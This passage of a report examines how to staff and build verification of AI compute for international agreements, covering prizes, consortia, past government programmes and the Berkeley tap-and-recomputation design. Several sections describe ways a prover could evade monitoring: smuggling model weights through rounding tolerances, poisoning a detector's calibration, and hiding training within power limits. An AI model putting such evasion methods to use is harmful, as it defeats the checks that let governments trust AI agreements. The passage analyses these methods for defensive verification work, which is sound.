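For AI, the benefit also depends on which proof system is adopted. Faster multiplication would help zkLLM, which uses elliptic curves, but not Sable, which avoids them. A prize for speeding up one operation can produce excellent code for a method that cryptographers later abandon. A prize for reducing the total time to prove a language model's answer would be safer, but much harder for beginners to enter.

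### Were the winners newcomers?

Some entrants were new to zero-knowledge proofs but already had rare skills. The Jane Street team entered in its free time, using the open-source tools the firm uses to design its own reprogrammable chips. The team won the multiplication contest for such chips with a circuit that could process 67 million curve points in about five seconds. Niall Emmart, who had worked at Nvidia, won two multiplication contests in 2022, according to the Zero Knowledge Podcast.

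Other winners already belonged to the field. They included teams from zkSync and the blockchain software company ConsenSys, whose researchers were leading contributors to an open-source cryptography library. A team from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University won $550,000 in one edition for speeding up proofs on graphics processors and $250,000 the following year, according to the university. Yrrid Software and Snarkify also won in both of the first two editions.

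Repeat winners suggest that much of the money went to the same few people, though it may also have kept them working on proofs. Nobody seems to have tracked which entrants changed careers. ZPrize attracted skilled outsiders for a few months, which would be useful for AI verification too, but the Jane Street engineers could win first place without changing jobs.

Prizes suit people who can afford to work without pay. The average award was about $138,000 per submission. The chipmaker's engineer from the earlier salary comparison would give up $118,000 by taking four months off, and a team of three would give up $354,000. Entrants are therefore likely to be people with spare time, or companies that would benefit from the work anyway. A contest can still be good value for the funder. zkSecurity's *ZPrize Came To An End! Who And How Did They Win $500,000?* describes a seven-month contest to prove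 that digital signatures were valid, in which two teams won with very different approaches, whereas a single grant would probably have produced only one of them.

Small prizes can attract many entries if the task is short. NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges* reports 76 entries for the first phase of a government contest on training AI models across separate private datasets. Twelve technical papers won a total of $157,000, or about $13,000 each on average. In the full contest, some teams built systems and others tried to break them, according to DrivenData, which runs data science competitions. A similar contest could identify people who are good at attacking AI verification equipment. It would be less useful for finding chip designers, because a short paper can't show that someone knows how to take a chip through manufacture.

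In its call, Longview considered both open and closed competitions for attackers. In a closed competition, organisers would check applicants' expertise and then give them time and resources. This is likely to produce better attacks on a tamper-resistant enclosure, because entrants need expensive equipment. An open competition is more likely to find someone no expert has heard of.

### Would a consortium bring in new people?

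In August 2026, Fist and colleagues proposed an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) that CAISI and industry would lead together. It would set technical goals, make grants, run prizes, arrange shared test hardware and coordinate building a data centre with built-in verification. Separately, the NSF would fund the underlying science. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology, would pay for complete prototypes, much as its predecessor ran Project Vela to detect nuclear tests.

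The simpler prizes would need no special equipment. Contestants might receive a data centre's power and temperature readings and have to work out whether it was training or running a model. Fist and colleagues think this may be easy when nobody is trying to hide anything, so they want the prizes to reward methods that still work against deliberate disguise. Other prizes would reward zero-knowledge proofs of AI work that take less computation.

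Fist and colleagues also propose a "grand challenge", an idea that Lucid Computing and others are already developing. Judges would first examine the teams' plans for weaknesses that a contest might miss, such as blackmail of an employee. Each team that passed would receive a budget and a small cluster of AI chips. The teams would sign mock agreements, for example to run models without training any, and win prizes for breaking the rules undetected or for catching another team breaking them. Fist and colleagues accept that contestants could not match the best attacks of a hostile state.

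Paying teams from the start would remove the main obstacle for people who can't afford to work unpaid. But the organisers would have to choose a handful of teams, and established experts would have an advantage. Requiring each team to include a few engineers from outside AI verification might spread the skill to more people, but also lead to some mistakes.

The consortium might also attract engineers whom grants can't, if chipmakers and cloud companies lent them to it and let them keep their company shares. A promise of staff from those companies would therefore be more useful than a promise of general support.

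Launching everything at once could leave projects bidding for the same people. If the consortium's own grants, the grand challenge, the data centre, DARPA's programme and the NSF's each needed four leaders, they would need 20 in total, and the middle estimate is that 16 are available. Fist and colleagues favour parallel efforts because they consider the work urgent. A consortium that tracked all five could at least stagger their start dates and avoid hiring one project's leader to start another.

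Money may be easier to find than leaders. Fist and colleagues point to X-Labs, a programme for problems that ordinary university and industry laboratories struggle to solve. The NSF has already allocated it $1.5 billion over ten years. One per cent of that, $15 million, would pay for about 12 engineers for three years. The law also lets federal agencies fund prizes with private donations, as long as the donors get no special treatment in return. The plan is only two months old, so it is too soon to judge it by its results.

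### Engineers or equipment?

Fist and colleagues describe hardware access as a major bottleneck, which suggests that some of the money could go to hardware instead. A $3 million rack would take 30 per cent of a $10 million budget and reduce the number of engineers it could fund from about eight to six. The prototyping cluster they describe as ideal would cost tens of millions and could use up even a $30 million programme.

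A $3 million rack is easier to justify if teams share it. Suppose that each of a team's eight engineers loses three months a year because they have no suitable machine to test on. The team loses two person-years annually, worth $800,000, or $2.4 million over three years. The rack would not quite pay for itself over that period with one such team, but it would with two. It would also give the field the equivalent of four more experienced people working full time, without anyone having to outbid an employer.

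Nobody has published how much time engineers lose this way, and it probably varies a lot. Jane Street's engineers tested their multiplication design on a rented machine that cost $1.65 an hour. Participants at the Berkeley workshop thought that small demonstrations of network taps could use parts already on sale. Amodo and Lucid Computing have their own racks. The case for shared hardware is strongest for work on enclosures and chips, which engineers can't do on rented machines. AI companies and cloud firms could help by donating older servers, since an engineer learning to detect drilling into an enclosure doesn't need the latest chip inside it.

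## What happened when governments paid to enlarge other specialist professions?

Governments have had to divide money between specialists and their equipment before. From 1959, Project Vela paid for seismology research so that the United States could detect nuclear tests. In the 1980s, DARPA's MOSIS service made chips from designs by students and researchers. CyberCorps still pays for cybersecurity degrees in return for government work. All three fields grew, but each also had other reasons to grow at the time.

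### Did Project Vela create seismologists?

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so a verifier had to use recordings made far away to tell the two apart. Only a few dozen institutions in the world practised seismology, and most kept their recordings on paper and rarely shared them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the field before Vela, the US research programme on detecting nuclear tests, as "still in a relatively primitive state".

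A presidential panel proposed a research programme, and in September 1959 the Defense Department gave the work to DARPA's predecessor. Vela Uniform, the seismic part of the project, funded research, measured seven underground nuclear explosions between 1963 and 1971, and set up a worldwide network of standard seismographs. The instruments were alike, so researchers could directly compare recordings from different continents. According to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*, the network had about 115 stations at its peak in the early 1970s. Vela's total cost is a poor guide to the cost of enlarging a profession because it includes satellites and nuclear explosions.

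The National Academies report that the number of earthquakes seismologists routinely located rose by a factor of three to five during the 1960s. Better instruments could have produced that increase without any new seismologists. The network also encouraged seismic research at institutions that had previously lacked modern equipment, which is better evidence that more people entered the field. The National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969) credits Vela with a great increase in the number of research programmes and calls the workforce that grew up in those years excellent. The committee behind it consisted mainly of seismologists who wanted government funding to continue, so they had good reason to praise the results.

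Besides Vela, the committee lists as causes the general expansion of science after the Second World War, the search for oil, and the International Geophysical Year, a large international research programme of 1957–58. Great earthquakes in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964 also gave seismologists much new material. So did the discovery that the sea floor spreads and carries the continents with it, though Vela's network supplied some of the evidence for that.

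The research took years to produce results. When the journal *Geophysics* planned a special issue on Vela-funded work, most contributors could not meet the deadline of September 1963, four years after the project began, though slow research may not have been the only reason. The editor allowed two more months and then received more papers than one issue normally holds, according to the journal's *Editorial Note*. Also in 1963, the negotiating governments banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because they could not agree on how to verify an underground ban.

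The Soviet Union began its own seismic research at about the same time, so each side gained experts it could trust. By 1969, when Vela was about eight years old by the committee's count, it was sharply reducing its support for basic research. The committee warned that the United States could lose the people it had trained. The earlier estimate for AI verification was that a student needs about eight years before she can lead a project, so a programme like Vela could start shrinking just as its first students became most useful.

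### How MOSIS let students make chips

In the late 1970s, researchers who needed a chip for a particular task often designed their own, but having it made was extremely expensive. DARPA set up MOSIS as a broker between these researchers and the factories, according to the Good Science Project's *MOSIS the 1980s DARPA silicon broker*. The service opened in 1981 at the University of Southern California and grew out of a programme that DARPA had started in 1978 to improve chip design at universities.

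A designer sent MOSIS a file over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The staff combined many designs on one silicon wafer, had a factory make it, and returned the finished chips. All About Circuits, an electronics website, says this cut the cost of a job from tens of thousands of dollars to an amount a research group could afford. For example, if 40 designs split a $40,000 production run equally, each would cost $1,000. According to DARPA's *MOSIS semiconductor service*, designers got their chips back in four to ten weeks.

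Use of MOSIS grew quickly. In the year to June 1985, it made 1,706 designs, according to MOSIS 2.0, a successor at the same university. That year DARPA and the NSF began a joint programme to give universities that taught chip design access to MOSIS. By June 1990, more than 140 universities could use it for teaching and more than 5,500 students were taking their chip design classes, according to an NSF award description on Grantome, a database of research grants. A blog post, *MOSIS in the 1980s* (2025), cites a DARPA history's total of 12,201 projects for the decade, which included designs from companies and government laboratories as well as universities.

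USC Viterbi's *MOSIS Free-Chips-for-Students Program Nears Quarter Century Mark* (2005) reports that 66,539 students learned chip design in associated programmes between 1990 and 2003. That average of about 4,750 a year is close to the number enrolled in 1990, so the programme seems to have reached its full size within about nine years of opening and stayed there. The students produced 13,734 designs, or about one for every five students, so many must have worked in groups or taken a course without having a chip made.

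Richard Brown, an engineering dean who wrote a detailed report on the programme, says that in many cases the courses "would not have been offered without MOSIS". This is stronger evidence than a count of students, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. But it is one supporter's judgement, published by the university that ran the service. The chip industry was also growing fast, which gave students a reason to take the courses anyway. DARPA's wider programme paid for new design software too, so MOSIS was not the only reason chip design became easier to learn.

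Making chips quickly would shorten the wait for feedback that slows the training of hardware security engineers. A student using MOSIS could test a chip, correct her mistakes and submit another within a year. But her chip would be much simpler, and she would not learn how to protect it from an attacker with laboratory equipment.

Universities still find that part hard to teach. The National Science Foundation's *2023 SFS Biennial Report* says that courses neglect physical attacks and the detection of counterfeit chips, mainly because few teachers have access to the instruments. The NSF has funded a project at the University of Florida that trains people to inspect hardware with advanced microscopes and X-ray systems. Another project, shared with the Florida Institute of Technology, lets students at other institutions use a hardware attack laboratory remotely. Such a laboratory spreads the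 cost of equipment much as MOSIS did, but students still need some practice on real devices.

### CyberCorps: a degree in return for government work

The NSF funded these courses through the same programme as the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, which pays a student's tuition and a living allowance for up to three years. In return, she works in government cybersecurity, or an approved equivalent, for as long as she held the scholarship. She normally has 18 months after graduation to start, or the scholarship becomes a debt.

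The programme began with 31 students in 2001 and had produced 5,341 graduates by October 2025, according to the National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). Its budget was about $63 million in fiscal 2024 and $72 million in fiscal 2025. About 840 people appear to have graduated in those two years, based on the NSF's 2023 and 2025 tables, so each graduate cost roughly $160,000. At that price, 100 graduates would cost $16 million, about four times the 2024 FlexHEG grants.

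The NSF gives a placement rate of 95.3 per cent, or 4,724 of 4,959 people. This excludes 410 recent graduates who were still looking for work and had not reached the 18-month limit. Including them lowers the rate to 88 per cent. Some of them will have found jobs since, but the group had grown from 179 two years earlier.

Among graduates first employed between 2015 and October 2025, about 81 per cent started within six months. It is less clear how long they stay in government. In a survey of 440 people who had completed their service one to eight years earlier, 48 per cent had spent less than three years in their first position and 32 per cent had spent at least four. But the survey counts a promotion to a different job at the same agency as a new position, so it cannot show how many people left for private companies.

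Scholars would have had a financial reason to leave. Those who graduated between 2020 and 2025 earned $84,587 on average. The average for those with doctorates was $115,056, less than half the midpoint of Nvidia's level 4 salary range for hardware security.

CyberCorps probably raises the quality of government recruits, since 72 per cent of supervisors considered its graduates better than others in similar posts. However, universities choose the students competitively, so they might have done well anyway, and some would have joined the government without a scholarship.

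The programme produces few people for AI verification. Only about 3.5 per cent of graduates earn doctorates, which at the recent rate would be about 15 people a year across all of cybersecurity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, consulted leaders of university programmes, some of whom wanted more doctoral places. A few awards do cover relevant skills. In 2024, for example, the NSF gave Florida Atlantic University $2.6 million for a programme that includes hardware security and new forms of cryptography.

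The service requirement also suits chip designers poorly, because a graduate who goes straight to a government office may never take a product through manufacture. Sandia National Laboratories, which has hired 207 graduates and makes some of its own chips, would be a better place to learn this. People who attack hardware could also gain relevant experience at the National Security Agency (NSA), which has hired 846 graduates, more than any other employer.

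### What did the hiring cuts of 2025 do to graduates?

The balance between students and employers was already worsening before the Trump administration took office. The programme's job fair in early January 2025 drew 946 students and 338 agency representatives, compared with 835 students and 426 representatives a year earlier. The number of students per representative therefore rose from 2.0 to 2.8.

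Then agencies stopped hiring, and from February NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and others began cancelling graduates' job offers, according to Defcros' *CyberCorps Talent Pipeline Struggles Due to Hiring Freezes*. The NSA announced a hiring freeze under a Defense Department order of 28 February. Senators warned in the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy* (2025) that private companies would hire most graduates of a similar Defense Department scholarship, for which the department budgets over $100,000 per student per year. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reported that many CyberCorps recruits were struggling with debt by October.

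The NSF stopped enrolling new scholars in autumn 2025 and resumed in January 2026. It paid for 76 students to do research at their own universities in the summer of 2025 so they could meet the programme's internship requirement. The following year, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told applicants it would take no CyberCorps interns for the summer. CyberScoop reported that this was the second year of disruption for some of them.

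By October 2025, 293 people had been required to repay their scholarships, about 5 per cent of everyone who had ever received one. The number may rise, because many of those who graduated during the freeze had not yet reached the deadline. Someone who finished in May 2025 has until November 2026 unless the NSF grants an extension.

Meanwhile, the government is paying to train more people. In July 2026 the NSF announced awards to 14 universities through the programme, which is now called CyberAICorps and covers AI as well as cybersecurity (MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* (2026)). A student who starts a two-year master's degree in autumn 2026 will look for a job in 2028, and agencies may not be hiring then.

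A similar scholarship for AI verification would be riskier for students, because no agency yet needs a steady supply of these specialists. A talented chip designer could avoid the risk by taking a job at Nvidia. The government could make the offer more attractive by naming the employer in advance, guaranteeing the job, or cancelling the debt if it withdrew the post. CyberCorps graduates can ask for relief in cases of extreme hardship, but the NSF reports only 21 releases or pending requests between 2018 and 2025.

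### Which of these conditions does AI verification have?

The table compares the three programmes with AI verification in October 2026. The entries are judgements, and some of the conditions changed during the programmes.

| Condition | Vela | MOSIS | CyberCorps | AI verification now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival private employers | Oil companies | Chipmakers, whose growth helped DARPA's wider aims | Security companies, but graduates owe up to three years' service | Chipmakers, AI laboratories and blockchain companies |
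| Committed government customer | Yes, though support for basic research fell by 1969 | Yes, DARPA | Yes, until agencies froze hiring | No, only pilots and proposals |
| Access to equipment | Worldwide network of instruments | Shared chip manufacture | Mostly ordinary computers | A few AI racks, little for attacking enclosures |
| Time available | No fixed date | No fixed date | Up to three years of study, then 18 months to find work | Unknown |

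Competition from private employers is probably stronger now than it was for any of the three programmes. DARPA did not need to worry much about this with MOSIS, because a student who joined a chipmaker still strengthened American chip design. AI verification would also gain something from such a student, since she would enter the adjacent pool, from which a future project could try to hire or borrow her. CyberCorps shows that a service requirement can hold people for a few years at below-market pay, at least if they are students with few other ways to pay for a degree. Such a requirement would be much less attractive to an engineer who already earns $354,000 a year.

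AI verification differs most clearly from Vela in lacking a committed government customer. The Defense Department started paying for seismology while negotiations were still going on, four years before any treaty, so researchers had an employer whether or not the talks succeeded. The US government has taken smaller steps on AI verification. It has ordered the creation of a reserve of outside AI experts, and it pays for the red team at Lucid Computing's test site. These steps may give a few people work, but neither commits the government to employing verification specialists for ten years. The consortium and the DARPA and NSF programmes that Fist and colleagues want would come closer to that commitment if the government funded them.

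CyberCorps also shows that a programme's legal basis does not protect its graduates from a hiring freeze. Paying a university or nonprofit in advance, under a contract lasting several years, might be safer than promising graduates federal jobs. Advance payment would not solve the problem that Vela's seismologists faced in 1969, when their main customer's priorities changed, though they could at least look for work in oil exploration or earthquake research. Hardware security engineers and cryptographers have even better alternatives, so a funding cut would harm them less than it would harm the verification projects they left.

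Some of the equipment is already available. Students can study OpenTitan's complete design and have their own chips made through shared manufacturing services, and cryptographers can rent AI chips by the hour. But outsiders have nowhere to damage tamper-resistant enclosures and find out what the sensors recorded. Experience with Vela and MOSIS suggests that shared equipment attracts people who could not otherwise have started, although neither programme measured how many stayed in the field.

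Time is the hardest condition to judge, because nobody knows whether or when governments will want a treaty. MOSIS took about nine years to reach 140 universities, and Vela's researchers were still finishing early papers after four years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deploying a third-party guarantee processor would take 2 to 4 years. If governments wanted one on that schedule, students who started training now would be too late to lead the design, though they could help test and maintain the processor. The project's leaders would have to be people who already know how to build secure chips or proof systems.

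## Can simpler designs or AI tools reduce the number of specialists needed?

A simpler verification system might need fewer of these leaders. Participants at the 2026 Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a minimum design that works with the AI chips data centres already have and doesn't require the prover and verifier to trust each other's chips. The prover declares its workloads, and the verifier checks them using devices added outside the chips and a sealed cluster that can release very little information.

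### The Berkeley design, step by step

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives the fullest public account of such a system, although it is a working draft by one researcher, Cankaya, and not the workshop's agreed text.

1. The prover declares its work and stores the data behind each declaration, such as every prompt and answer.
2. Network taps compute a hash of the traffic and send only the hash to the verifier.
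3. The verifier picks records at random, and the prover enters the original data into a sealed cluster on its own site.
4. The cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the work and releases only an answer in an agreed format.
5. Guards, cameras and radio sensors check that nobody has added an unmonitored connection. Memory wipes and accounting for chip time help to expose work that the prover never declared.

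Sampling keeps the number of checks low. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96), however large the data centre is. But a hardware fault could also cause a mismatch, so the two governments would need to agree on a procedure for finding the cause before either accused the other.

The prover worries that the taps will leak its secrets, and the verifier worries that the prover will hide messages in ordinary traffic. Cankaya and colleagues address both problems with a gateway at the data centre's connection to the outside world. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier. The gateway also releases data on a fixed schedule and uses random numbers to overwrite any fields that could carry a hidden message.

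Neither side can be allowed to choose those numbers, so each commits to a number before seeing the other's. The gateway then combines the two by writing 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they match. If the prover commits to 1011 and the verifier to 0110, the result is 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random, and both sides can check through their own splitters that the gateway used it.

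This removes the need for some, but not all, of the scarcest skills. The table below is inferred from the tasks in the two designs.

| Occupation | Work avoided | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security designer | New features in AI chips, enclosures that have to resist a state unaided | Simple processors that each side makes for itself, attacks on the taps |
| Firmware engineer | Secure boot and logging inside the AI chip | Secure software for the sealed cluster |
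| Cryptographer | Fast proofs for large models | Review of the hashes and the random-number exchange |
| Network hardware engineer | None | Taps that keep up with data-centre traffic |
| Machine-learning systems engineer | None | Exact recomputation, accounting for chip time |

Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to build a demonstration gateway in a few months. If that means five engineers for six months, the work would take 2.5 person-years, compared with at least 42 for FlexHEG. But the gateway is only one part of the system, and nobody has tested it in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. The gateway also can't detect a forbidden computation whose results stay inside the building.

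### Ready-made cards or programmable chips?

Engineers can build a demonstration tap from a smartNIC (a network card with its own processor) or an FPGA (a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture). Participants at Berkeley considered smartNICs easier to use in experiments and FPGAs better for security.

Many network programmers could write software for a smartNIC, but an attacker might exploit any line of it. An FPGA can compute hashes in a fixed circuit without software, which is what Cankaya wants for the final taps. A digital hardware engineer has to design that circuit. A project short of such engineers could start with smartNICs and switch to FPGAs later, but it would have to rebuild much of the tap, and attacks on the smartNIC version would be weak evidence about the security of the FPGA version.

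An FPGA also comes from a factory that one side may not trust. Like Petrie and Aarne, Cankaya suggests combining several devices from different suppliers, in this case by comparing the devices' hashes. This gives the engineers more devices to test.

### Does recomputation catch a different model?

Recomputation is useful only if the verifier can distinguish cheating from harmless rounding differences. *DiFR* (2025), the method Amodo is using in its pilot, makes this distinction with a statistical test. The prover declares the model, number format, sampling settings and random seed used for each answer. The verifier runs the declared model on the same prompt and answer, and measures how far its predictions differ from what the prover produced. Small differences are consistent with rounding, while larger ones suggest the prover used another model or other settings.

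A dishonest prover can hide information within the differences the verifier tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is

0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, with every chip producing answers at full speed. Fake hardware failures, by contrast, would carry only about a thousand bits a day.

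The prover could close most of this gap by making its results exactly reproducible. Cankaya and colleagues point to software from the Chinese company DeepSeek that does this, supposedly with little loss of speed. The verifier then has to re-run the work on the same type of chip or imitate that chip exactly in software, and both are jobs for machine-learning systems engineers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a data centre both sides trust to do such re-runs is "a tall order". The Berkeley design replaces that trust with guards, random inspections and repeated computation on different machines, but it still needs people who can secure the cluster.

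### Can a meter recognise hidden training?

If a meter could reliably distinguish training from inference, the verifier would need to recompute much less. Three experiments tested this on real chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of an H200 hosted by Amodo. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also measured the current of an Amodo-hosted H200, but fitted its detector only to declared work, so it flags anything unfamiliar.

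| Experiment | What it covered | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings, 17 AI models | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours, one small AI model | 0.6% of inference recordings wrongly flagged | At least 99.9% detected |

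The first two experiments found that detection is weak when the operator trains a small add-on to the model and scatters the updates among long stretches of ordinary inference. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the brief, deep dip in power when the model's weights change. Kimpson's experiment, the third, scored higher but did not test this disguise, so its method is not necessarily the best. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheater would need more chips or more time.

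Rahman and Tajdari's result holds only if the operator cannot falsify the chip's readings. They call for signed messages, secure boot for the monitoring software and a protected way to read the counters. Building these protections is work for hardware security engineers, so the method doesn't remove the need for such specialists. An external probe avoids the problem of falsified readings, but somebody has to install and guard it.

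Kimpson's detector has a different weakness. The verifier must first calibrate it with recordings of honest work on the prover's own chip, and the prover can include training in them. The alarm threshold is set so that 5 per cent of 340 five-second recordings lie above it. If the prover adds 18 recordings of training, or 90 seconds, they make up just over 5 per cent of the new total, and the threshold rises to their level. This reduced detection of the best-hidden training run from 100 per cent to zero. The detector still flagged ordinary, undisguised training, so a test with such training would not reveal the problem. An engineer who understands this weakness therefore has to supervise the recording.

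False alarms also create work. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, though a single alarm is a poor basis for estimating the rate. A real system would have to combine readings from many chips or set a higher threshold for alarms, and specialists would have to work out how much hidden training would then go undetected.

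### How much work could a cheater hide?

Recognising a type of work is different from measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why power is a weak measure of quantity. The energy an operation needs depends on the numbers, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls. Leaving aside energy for cooling and other overheads,

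hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (highest cost − lowest cost) ÷ cost of a hidden operation

Suppose the prover declares 100 operations, and an honest operation could use anywhere from 1 to 1.5 units of energy. The verifier has to accept a total of up to 150 units. If the prover does the declared work with 100 units, it has 50 left for hidden operations. If each of those uses half a unit, it can run 100 of them, provided the chip has enough free time.

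On Nvidia A100 chips, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to as much as 116 per cent of the chips' capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. The researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. When the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the upper limit fell from 116 to 5.9 per cent. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, that is still equivalent to 590 chips working full time.

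One power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models one large training run among smaller ones behind a single meter. It reports that the method detected training hidden in workloads declared as inference, but only in simulated data. The difference in power use between training and inference may also shrink. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge.

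### What have the pilots tested?

Amodo is combining network taps and DiFR in one system, but does not appear to have published results from it. The two experiments on its H200s tested power readings, a separate part of its work. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo's own review of the field rates the security of recomputation servers, checks on tap installation, and physical security as "not on track". Attacks on recomputation have not started.

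Lucid Computing's first configuration covers 16 H100s in two servers at a government-funded research institute. It is meant to verify where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. An FPGA board starts before the server, checks the firmware and signs power readings. A programmable network card restricts traffic. The system also uses confidential computing, so it relies more on the chipmaker than the Berkeley design does.

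The institute's team decides how to attack the equipment, and Lucid does not see the plan in advance. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent. An error of that size is less than two chips' worth of work on 16 chips, but 10,000 chips' worth on 100,000. Lucid says that scaling up is unsolved and that the system is not good enough for a treaty. The project is due to take 18 months.

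Pilots can also train people. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers qualified researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish their findings. The offer does not guarantee AI chips, but a network engineer could learn a lot about installing taps without them.

### Which engineering work can AI do?

AI already helps with narrow parts of chip design. TweakTown's *NVIDIA H100 GPU has nearly 13,000 AI-designed arithmetic circuits* reports an Nvidia researcher's claim that the H100 contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI. These circuits do arithmetic, so engineers can readily check their answers. Security is harder to check, since a circuit can compute correctly and still leak a key. SiliconANGLE (July 2026) quoted an Nvidia executive promoting AI agents that run simulations and help design chips, but without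 measurements to support the claim.

In 2025, Nvidia researchers published a set of realistic chip-design problems. The best models wrote correct code at the first attempt at most 34 per cent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is probably much higher now. But passing a functional test is not evidence that a design will withstand an attack.

AI has a stronger record of finding flaws in software. In the final of a DARPA contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs, and repaired 43. An AI auditor also found the OpenVM fault described earlier. Much firmware resembles the programs in the contest, so firmware teams could probably benefit soon. Designers of tamper-resistant enclosures would benefit less, because software can't do physical tests such as drilling through the mesh and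 checking what the sensors record.

For cryptographers, the clearest examples are Anthropic's and Succinct's work with Claude, described earlier. Neither company compared the work with that of a team without AI, so the labour saved is unknown.

A rough calculation shows how review limits the savings. Suppose 70 per cent of FlexHEG's 42 person-years is design and testing that AI makes three times faster, while the other 30 per cent is expert review and physical work that it does not speed up. The total becomes

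42 × (0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 3) ≈ 22 person-years

AI removes almost half the labour, but experts still have to do all 12.6 person-years of the slow part. If AI also produces more code than people would have written, the experts will have more to review.

### Would a rival state accept the result?

The main objection to relying on AI is that security depends on skilled people trying to break a system. An AI that finds no flaws may have missed one, and the other side could have a better AI. These are good reasons to keep human attackers, but they could leave routine searches to AI and spend their time on attacks that need a laboratory. Both governments could also run their own AI auditors on the same open design, which would be cheaper than doubling their staff.

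Confidentiality makes it harder for chipmakers to use AI tools. Nvidia is unlikely to let an outside AI company read the plans for its next chip, and export rules may forbid sharing them abroad. A chipmaker can avoid sharing its plans by running a model on its own servers. Confidentiality is hardly a problem for OpenTitan or the Berkeley taps, whose designs need to be public.

A Chinese official might still suspect that an American AI had hidden a backdoor in the code, and an American official might suspect the same of a Chinese AI. Machine-checked proofs can partly address this concern. The two governments first agree on an exact statement, such as "this tap sends nothing except hashes of the traffic". An AI then writes the code and a proof that the code satisfies the statement. Each government checks the proof with its own program, which can be small enough for its experts to read in full.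 The program rejects any proof with a false step, so neither government has to trust the proof's author.

A proof can be valid even if the statement it proves omits a necessary condition. In the earlier rounding example, a cryptographer who forgot to limit the remainder could obtain a valid proof about a system that accepts false answers. Each side therefore needs people who can recognise what a statement leaves out. They also have to confirm that the device runs the code in the proof and that its circuits do not leak secrets through timing or power use. AI could do much of the proving, but these checks still require a cryptographer and a hardware security engineer whom each government trusts.
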